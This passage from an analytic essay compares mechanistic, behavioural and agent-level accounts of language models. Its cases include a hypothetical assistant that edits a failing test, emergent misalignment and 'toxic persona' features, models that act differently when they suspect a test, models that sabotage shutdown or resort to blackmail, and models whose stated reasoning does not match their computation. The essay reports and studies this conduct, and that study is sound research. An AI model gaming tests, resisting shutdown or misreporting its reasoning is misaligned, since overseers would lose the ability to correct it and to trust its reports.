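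Whether a model recognises a test is the hardest condition to add. If the model writes in its reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, researchers can treat the remark as another output and check whether edits are rarer in runs that contain it. If it writes nothing of the kind, they can make the tests more realistic and see whether its behaviour changes. But no change could mean either that recognition has no effect or that the model still recognised the more realistic tests. To distinguish these possibilities using behaviour alone, researchers would need some tasks that they knew the model took to be real. Otherwise they would have to look for the recognition in its activations and try to change it there.

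## Does describing a model as an agent add anything?

When we say that a model recognises a test, we attribute a belief to it. People talk this way about chess programs and thermostats too, usually without claiming that the machine has a mind. Daniel Dennett thought such talk was justified whenever it led to good predictions.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it works as its makers intended, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what a rational agent in the thing's situation ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

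From the design stance, we would expect the shipping assistant to repair the program, because its developers built it to do that. A user who took the intentional stance might suppose that it wanted the test to pass and believed it could edit the test file, and so might predict that it would do so once the honest repairs had failed. A mechanistic description doesn't fit neatly into any of the three stances. It can include a circuit's function, as a design-stance description would, but the circuit came from training and nobody designed it.

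Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). "Voluminously" matters because one lucky prediction proves very little. If we suppose that a stone wants to stay where it is, we will correctly predict that it will stay there, but we will learn nothing new.

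### List's realism about agents

Christian List, who with Menzies defended higher-level causes against the exclusion argument, adopts Dennett's test but interprets it differently. He first answers the objection that an AI system only runs an algorithm, so it cannot have goals. A computer is a physical system with electricity flowing through microchips, but software engineers also have to describe it as running applications, and both descriptions are correct. Likewise, neuroscientists can describe a voter's neurons while political scientists explain her vote by her preferences. An algorithmic description of an assistant therefore doesn't make an agent-level description of it incorrect. This argument answers the objection, but it doesn't show that any particular agent-level description is true.

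List and Dennett disagree about whether agency depends on the interpreter. Dennett defines an agent as anything whose behaviour can be predicted by treating it as one. List treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. On his view, we could explain a system well as an agent and still be wrong that it is one. If the shipping assistant turned out to be replaying a stored script, List could withdraw the claim that it had wanted anything, even if that claim had predicted its behaviour perfectly. His view therefore gives mechanistic evidence a role that Dennett's definition does not.

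List also wants to avoid finding agents everywhere. He thinks we should regard a system as a choice-making agent with free will only if this explains it clearly better than the alternative, and he excludes thermostats and chess computers on these grounds. A chess computer can be described as choosing the move it values most, or as a device with a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. This example is less clear than he needs it to be, since he concedes in a footnote that the second description may still include the choice if writing down the rule requires the computer's scoring of moves.

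List suggests that the agent-level view may be warranted for more complex systems when other explanations are practically infeasible. But feasibility depends on the investigator's tools as well as on the system. If interpretability researchers learned to explain every test edit from activations, the case for calling the assistant an agent would weaken even though the assistant had not changed. In an earlier version of the same paper, List (2024) asked whether the agent-level view was "explanatorily indispensable". In the later version, List asks for "good explanatory reasons", which better tools are less likely to remove.

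*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a published critique, cites evidence that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. List separates the question of free will from that of consciousness and defines beliefs and desires by what they do. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they should be or ranks the possibilities. This approach seems right for explaining an edit, since a user can ask what the assistant was aiming at without settling whether it felt anything.

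### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory gives the agent-level description a mathematical form. Suppose the shipping assistant can repair the program (R), flag the test for the user (F) or edit the test (E), and prefers them in that order. We can represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 100, 5 and 0.

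Risky choices tell us more. Set the utility of R at 1 and that of E at 0, and offer the assistant a choice between F for certain and a gamble that gives R with probability p and E otherwise. If it is indifferent when p is 0.6, the utility of F is 0.6. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(gamble) = p × U(R) + (1 − p) × U(E)

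We can now predict choices we have not observed. The assistant should prefer a gamble with a 70% chance of R to flagging the test, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. It should also prefer an even chance of F or E, worth 0.3, to a 25% chance of R and a 75% chance of E, worth 0.25.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences have this form exactly when they meet four conditions:

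- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers R to F and F to E, it prefers R to E.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if it prefers R to F, it also prefers a gamble containing R to the same gamble with F in its place.

No utility function can represent preferences that contain even one cycle. If the assistant prefers R to F, F to E and E to R, then U(R) must be greater than U(F), U(F) greater than U(E), and U(E) greater than U(R). U(R) would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

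### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a function in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one about AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

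Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This allows for occasional inconsistency, but it can't fit a cycle in which each option regularly beats the next.

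Larger models gave more decisive answers, and fitted utilities predicted their other choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from the activations more accurately in larger models.

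These results make it unlikely that the answers are arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked the outcomes much the same way each time.

The order of the options mattered more. When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. In support, they report that GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit better. Their interpretation is plausible,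 but if someone asks the question in only one order, that order determines the answer in these cases, and the averaged utilities cannot predict it.

The form of the question can matter as well. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked outright. Later work on numerical judgements gives less support to a single utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce the average values that models give, and finds that it could not. Those models were judging on behalf of a person described to them, so the finding concerns their ability to represent someone else's preferences more than any preferences of their own. *Would a Large Language Model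 Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reviews studies of model choices that also had mixed results. In one, ChatGPT made more coherent budgeting decisions than human subjects, while another found irregularities when models chose between money and comfort.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model could rank outcomes coherently without the ranking influencing what it does when it isn't asked to rank anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among religions, animal species, nationalities and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so this part of the earlier work replicated well.

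They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a passage from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was either one of the model's favourites or one near the bottom of its ranking. Three language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for favoured outcomes should have been better.

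These entries were not reliably better. They won 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without one. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. The models also did not simply ignore the consequences of winning, because their work was worse when winning would fund something generally harmful than when there was no sponsor.

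A defender of the utilities could fairly point out that people also prefer one charity to another without writing better essays for it, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and their refusals. But a utility function that predicts only answers to questions about preference is a behavioural description, because it summarises which letter a model will choose. An agent-level description also has to predict other kinds of action. Gerson and Aditya's board games come closer to showing this, since the models hacked more when hints became more expensive, without anyone asking what they preferred.

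### Does some utility function fit any behaviour?

Any system, whether a coding assistant or a stone, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else. Even the cycle among R, F and E disappears if we count "editing when the alternative was repairing" and "editing when the alternative was flagging" as different options. If we can always find a utility function that fits, finding one tells us nothing about the system.

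MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, reply by measuring how much a goal improves prediction. When the system has k possible actions, the measure for a single decision is

G = average of ln P(action | goal) − ln(1/k)

The first term measures how well the goal predicts the system's actions, and the second measures how well chance would predict them. The system does not have to act perfectly, because the goal only makes better actions more probable. A parameter fitted to the behaviour determines how much more probable.

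Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction from the goal of getting cheese gives

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Moving at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. One that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure treats avoidance and pursuit as equally purposeful.

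The measure avoids the trivial utility function if researchers define goals by something other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A stone scores zero because it cannot affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because any fixed pattern of actions counts as perfectly directed at producing itself. For the shipping assistant, a better variable would be whether the test passes.

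Reaching a goal is also better evidence that a system is pursuing it when the goal is difficult. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area from one square to four and measured the best possible play for each version. The score for the stated goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving would reach it. Very few of the commands an assistant could type would make a failing test pass, so an assistant that repeatedly finds one is probably not doing so by accident.

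This still doesn't show whether the assistant wanted an easy pass or meant to correct a misprint, since both purposes would score well on cases like the shipping test. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal can predict behaviour well in one setting only because it accompanies the real goal there. They suggest that changing the system's circumstances might expose the difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to cheese may want that piece, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and each goal could give a different score. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the score measures only how well a formal model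 fits the system.

The score does depend on choices the researcher makes, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that it depends heavily on which variables one measures. But a quantity can still be objective once those choices are made. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are objective. Agency could likewise be relative to a frame that specifies which parts belong to the system, which of its outputs count as actions and which goals are under consideration. The question "Is this model an agent?" would then have no answer until someone stated the frame, but two researchers with the same frame and data should get the same score.

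### What a capable agent has to know

An agent-level description attributes beliefs as well as goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of what its actions lead to. Such a model is one kind of belief, so the proof answers, for that kind, a sceptic who suspects that beliefs and goals exist only in the interpreter's account.

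Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. The goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then anyone who can see how the agent acts for each goal can work out an estimate P̂ with

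|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 that handles 51 sub-goals gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the truth. If it could handle 5,001, the estimate would be within about 0.011. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore know more about its surroundings.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that retrying an upload succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next ten tries, either at most six successes or more than six. A good agent chooses more than six, which has a 65% chance. If the threshold rises to seven, it switches to "at most seven", because more than seven has only a 38% chance. The switching point shows that the agent treats the success rate as about 0.7, without anyone having to examine its activations or ask it for an estimate.

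The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its probabilities do not change. A real software project satisfies few of these conditions. In experiments in an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that cannot see the whole environment. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of the environment's probabilities.

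The theorem connects the agent-level description to the mechanistic one. A model's weights determine how it acts, so if its actions contain accurate information about the world, the weights must contain it too. This favours List's realism, at least about beliefs. However, the theorem doesn't show interpretability researchers where to look for this information, and the network may have no separate part recognisable as a map of the world. Richens and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that the agent uses the information to plan.

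An agent's behaviour alone does not identify its goals. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning uses a goal and a model of the world to work out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the behaviour and the world model to infer the goal. Their own method uses the behaviour and the goal to infer the world model. A user who sees only the shipping assistant's edit knows its behaviour, but not its goal or its beliefs. The assistant may want an easy pass and correctly believe that the charge should be 12.40, or it may want correct tests and falsely believe that the charge should be 11.90.

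### Which agent?

In the world-model theorem, the agent gets its goal from an instruction and would pursue a different goal if instructed differently. Language models also take most of their goals from a prompt, so it is not obvious that the model itself is the agent we should describe. List says that free will, if an AI system has it, belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person, rather than her brain, makes choices. This rules out the hardware but leaves open whether the agent is the model, a character the model plays or the deployed system.

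Mazeika and colleagues provide evidence that a model's measured preferences depend on the character it plays. They told a model that it was a particular American politician and repeated the questions about preferences. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same weights thus produced very different utility functions, each of which could be coherent. Without such an instruction, researchers may be measuring the preferences of the assistant character that developers trained the model to play by default. Some researchers look for such characters in the model's activations.

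Someone who thinks the model itself is the agent could compare it to an actor, who has her own preferences whatever part she is playing. To support this, researchers would have to find preferences that stay the same when the model plays many different characters. The stability of GPT-4o's answers across languages and typing errors is not enough, because those tests did not involve giving the model a different character to play.

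Some beliefs belong to neither the model nor a character. In the earlier example, the assistant wrote itself a note on Monday, and its belief on Tuesday that the charge in the test was wrong depended on a file the harness had saved. If someone deleted the file, the belief would disappear, though the weights and the assistant's character would stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues make the related point that a measurement fully captures the goal-directedness of an instruction-following agent only if it includes the instruction.

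A company that wants to stop its own assistant from editing tests can treat the deployed system as the agent, because it can change the prompt, the notes and the access to files. A developer who wants to know whether the model will edit tests for other customers needs a description of the model that holds across prompts and harnesses. If the wish for an easy pass appears only with certain instructions, that description should say that the model tends to acquire the wish when given those instructions. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model wants an easy pass in general.

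## When the descriptions are compared on one model, do they agree?

A claim about what a model wants or believes is easier to assess alongside a mechanistic or behavioural description of the same model. Researchers have made such comparisons for arithmetic, bad character, test recognition and apparent self-preservation. One description sometimes confirmed or corrected another, but some comparisons left the question open.

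### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method most people learn at school. A user would probably take this as a report of what the model had just done.

The attribution graph for the same answer shows a different procedure, with two groups of features working in parallel. One group made a rough estimate: it combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, and its features for 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table.

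The two groups can find the answer only together, and they do so without carrying a 1. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92, so it must be the answer. The estimate can be fairly poor, because anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same result.

An intervention supports the part about last digits. The same features were active when Haiku predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

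The mechanistic description therefore corrects the model's account of its own reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. Much of the ordinary description still holds, since Haiku did add the two numbers and the last digits did matter. A generous user could also read the reply as a proof that 95 is right rather than an account of how Haiku got it, in which case there is nothing to correct.

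The main doubt is how much of the calculation the graph captured, because such graphs leave out part of what a model does. The model's mistakes could provide a further check. An answer of 85 instead of 95 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from an estimate below 90. An answer of 105 could come from an estimate above 100, but it would be an odd mistake for someone carrying digits. If a model often overshot by exactly ten, this would support the graph's account without another look at the model's activations.

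A model's account of its reasoning can also be correct. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 in a longer problem, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In another version, the user suggested an answer, and Haiku adjusted its steps to reach it. All three written explanations could look equally sound to a user who saw only the text.

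### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow set of coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

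It is natural to say that the model has become a nasty character. The researchers measured this by how often its answers to 44 questions showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They then looked for the cause inside the model:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and described the activations using a sparse dictionary of 2.1 million features.
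2. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these directions to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which these ten features were most active to find out what each one represented.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined.

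They think GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from the text in its original training. A nasty character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens that character and brings out its other behaviour. This would explain why the effect is broader than the description "writes insecure code" suggests. A reasoning model that the team had rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Here the agent-level and mechanistic descriptions support each other.

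The feature also detected changes that the behavioural test missed. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored zero, although the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A company could treat increased activity in the feature as a warning that its 44 questions were too narrow, but it would need more behavioural tests to find out what had changed.

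### Cause, correlate or reduction?

Changing the toxic persona feature changes the model's answers, so the feature affects the trait and is not just correlated with it. But Nagel's account of reduction requires an exact match, and the feature does not match the trait exactly. Adding it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature matched any of the mixtures.

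A reduction would therefore have to identify bad character with some combination of features. Kim's proposal allows this, and the combination might be similar from one model to the next. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around a model's safeguards. Adding one such feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and subtracting one brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

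Researchers have also looked for signs of such features in models before they go wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any harmful training, then compared their effects with those of random directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results suggest that the fine-tuning strengthened something already present.

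The description "a nasty character took over" is less certain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving the way it answers questionnaires in other characters. If the default assistant still became malicious, its character could change without this damage. If it did not, the damage would look like part of the cause.

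The evidence so far supports a local and partial reduction. Researchers can explain much of one model's bad behaviour by ten features, and they can change the behaviour by changing those features. They have not shown that having a bad character consists in having those features active. The reduction also depends on the agent-level description, because the researchers selected the ten features from 2.1 million by grading answers for malicious intent.

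### Recognising a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a real example similar to the hypothetical assistant that edited fewer tests when it recognised an evaluation. It often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated the model externally, could not rule out that suspecting a test had partly caused its low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Its behaviour alone was consistent with the model being honest in general or only when it thought someone was checking.

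Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test of this question in which researchers changed the model's activations. They chose 14 directions that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten were dictionary features with labels such as "Fictional content and entities", and the other four came from pairs of contrasting texts. For one of these four, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the activations against the chosen directions at every token while the model handled situations in which it could misbehave.

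| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved after inhibition | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the first test, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but only some of them made it misbehave. The researchers also inhibited ten random features by the same amount as the chosen ones. This reduced the mentions by less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results.

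If the inhibition worked as intended, recognition of tests could account for about three quarters (8 or 9 out of 11) of the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 on the invented temptations. It would account for much less of the difference on research sabotage. Both estimates are rough, partly because the first uses the most effective of 14 directions and inhibition may leave some recognition in place. Still, they suggest that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than Sonnet 4 for other reasons too. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same interventions and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

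The intervention may also have done more than remove a belief. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After inhibition, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. This might mean that an unspoken suspicion of a test had kept it from deleting them, but Anthropic acknowledges that the inhibition may instead have impaired its reasoning. Impaired reasoning less easily explains a second scenario, in which the model wrote that using data marked "DO NOT USE" violated the policy and then used it anyway.

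A direction could also combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well. Inhibiting it would then increase misbehaviour even if the model's view of its situation made no difference. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting texts do not mention good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. The same problem arose with parasite features, where a mapping mixed two directions, so one direction appeared to cause the other's effect.

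The mechanistic evidence therefore partly confirms the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the scenario. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do. The model's activations also largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A model can evidently recognise a test without that recognition changing its behaviour much.

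### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This behaviour is consistent with both self-preservation and a goal of only finishing the work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same environment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Sometimes it treated the warning as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. When the team clarified in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The team then removed the conflict by asking the models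 to shut down only after finishing their tasks, and they complied every time.

This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused the model's behaviour in that environment. Clarifying a sentence should not make a strong drive to survive disappear, though it might do so for a weak one if the model gave more weight to following instructions. The team does not claim to have ruled out a weak drive, and concludes only that the environment is a poor place to look for a drive to survive.

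Critics of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* thought it set up a false choice. They argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off, so the goal of completing the maths problems produces self-preservation as a by-product. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning in one case, but this doesn't show that the model never reasoned this way.

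One of the investigators replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, people can also use the prompt to tell it that allowing a shutdown comes first. A goal that the model brought to every conversation would be much harder to control. The main critic was less reassured, because even a model with no lasting goal could work out the advantages of staying on each time it received a new task. Their disagreement depends largely on whether written priorities will keep working as models become more capable, and the evidence that three models obeyed one clarified instruction can't settle that.

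*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* supports part of each side's case. In more than 100,000 trials, several of the thirteen models tested sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The strength and clarity of the instructions affected how often they did so. But models were consistently less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules. If unclear priorities fully explained the interference, we might expect an instruction there to work better.

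Another reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models turned to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though nobody had given them an explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Therefore, the maths environment may not be typical.

In this dispute, behavioural evidence corrected one agent-level claim, that resistance to shutdown in the maths environment showed a drive to survive, but did not establish which motive was at work instead. The team did not look for the motive in the models' activations. A commenter suggested searching for an "avoid shutdown" direction and checking whether it becomes more active with certain instructions. Anyone who found one would still need to determine whether it represented a wish to stay on for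 its own sake or a conclusion that staying on would help with the maths.

### Reading beliefs and desires from activations

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, which looks for beliefs and desires directly inside AI systems. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the charge in the test is wrong". Believing a proposition and wanting it to be true are different attitudes to it. Chalmers wants researchers to be able to log these attitudes as a system works, instead of listing its active features.

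With a reliable log, a user could tell whether the shipping assistant wanted an easy pass or meant to correct a misprint. If the log showed that the assistant believed 12.40 was correct, the user could rule out the misprint explanation.

Features do not yet provide such a log. The directions that Anthropic inhibited in Sonnet 4.5 included one for fiction and one for suspicious content. A model summarising a novel could have an active fiction feature without believing that its own situation is fictional. To show that a model believes it is being tested, researchers would have to show that it connects the idea of a test with its present circumstances, and that it believes this rather than merely considering it.

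Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to describe some of the steps in between. They think of understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects different descriptions of one thing through a single feature.
- State-of-the-world understanding: it connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
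- Principled understanding: it has a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them one by one.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in many languages, and it reached its highest activity only for that bridge. It might still merely correlate with the bridge, so they also require the feature to affect the model's behaviour and help explain the model's success. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

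That answer is false, and a concept has to allow for such mistakes. If a feature represented whatever happened to activate it, it could never misrepresent anything. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one response, that training gives features a function. Training preserved the bridge feature because it helped the model predict text about the bridge, so using it to describe Claude's own body counts as an error. Researchers can then judge correctness without asking what the model feels. But this standard depends on the model's history as well as its present activations, so two identical sets of weights with different origins might represent different things.

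The tiers also help with the addition example. A small network trained on modular addition may first memorise answers and then switch to a general method, which is close to what Beckmann and Queloz mean by principled understanding. Haiku combines the two. Its table of last digits looks memorised, but it uses the same entries for sums, references and astronomical measurements. Beckmann and Queloz expect this because they think sophisticated mechanisms and simple shortcuts operate side by side in one model. It is therefore more useful to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands addition.

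A belief about the charge in a test would belong mostly to the second tier, since it connects a particular price with a particular parcel. The tiers do not include desires, because they describe kinds of understanding. A model could represent that editing the test will make it pass without being inclined to edit it. Chalmers's proposal covers both beliefs and desires, but it is difficult to calibrate. To train a method that detects the wish for an easy pass, researchers would need examples where they already knew the model had that wish. They would have to get these from behaviour, from instructions they gave the model, or from an earlier theory of what wanting is.

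### What follows for pluralism

The addition example counts against versions of pluralism that treat each description as valid from its own point of view and immune to criticism from the others. "It carried the 1" sounds like a remark about how an agent reasoned, but it also makes a claim about intermediate steps, and someone who looks inside the model can find that those steps did not occur. If the user had said only that Haiku was trying to give the right answer, the graph would have provided little evidence for or against it. The descriptions constrain one another where their claims overlap, and people often make them overlap without noticing.

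The mechanistic description does not automatically take precedence. Anthropic excluded garbled responses from its results on Sonnet 4.5, because misbehaviour in a model that can no longer write sensibly would be weak evidence of its normal motives. Anthropic therefore used behaviour to help decide which changes to the activations were informative. Similarly, the toxic persona feature was named after the texts that activated it, but tests of different kinds of bad behaviour showed that the name described only part of what had gone wrong.

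Agreement between the descriptions can be weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptions help to shape one another. Wang and colleagues chose features that made GPT-4o malicious, so counting that effect as independent confirmation would be circular. The warning at 5% bad data is better evidence, since they had not selected the feature for that. The discovery of similar features in other models is also better evidence.

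These corrections fit Mitchell's pluralism, in which someone has to work out how partial explanations combine, better than they fit the picture of a road map beside a geological map. But they also fit reductionism, because anyone who thinks that beliefs and goals are patterns in activations will expect evidence about activations to correct claims about them, so the corrections cannot decide between the two views. Two descriptions can constrain each other even if neither replaces the other. For example, measuring a gas's temperature can expose a mistake about its molecules, whether or not one thinks that the theory of heat is part of mechanics.

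## Are all three descriptions needed?

The three descriptions of an AI model can correct one another even if one of them is dispensable. Similarly, a thermometer can reveal a mistake about a gas's molecules, but someone who could follow every molecule wouldn't need it. To show that all three descriptions are needed, someone has to identify a question that can't be answered if any one of them is missing.

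### A test with pairs of systems

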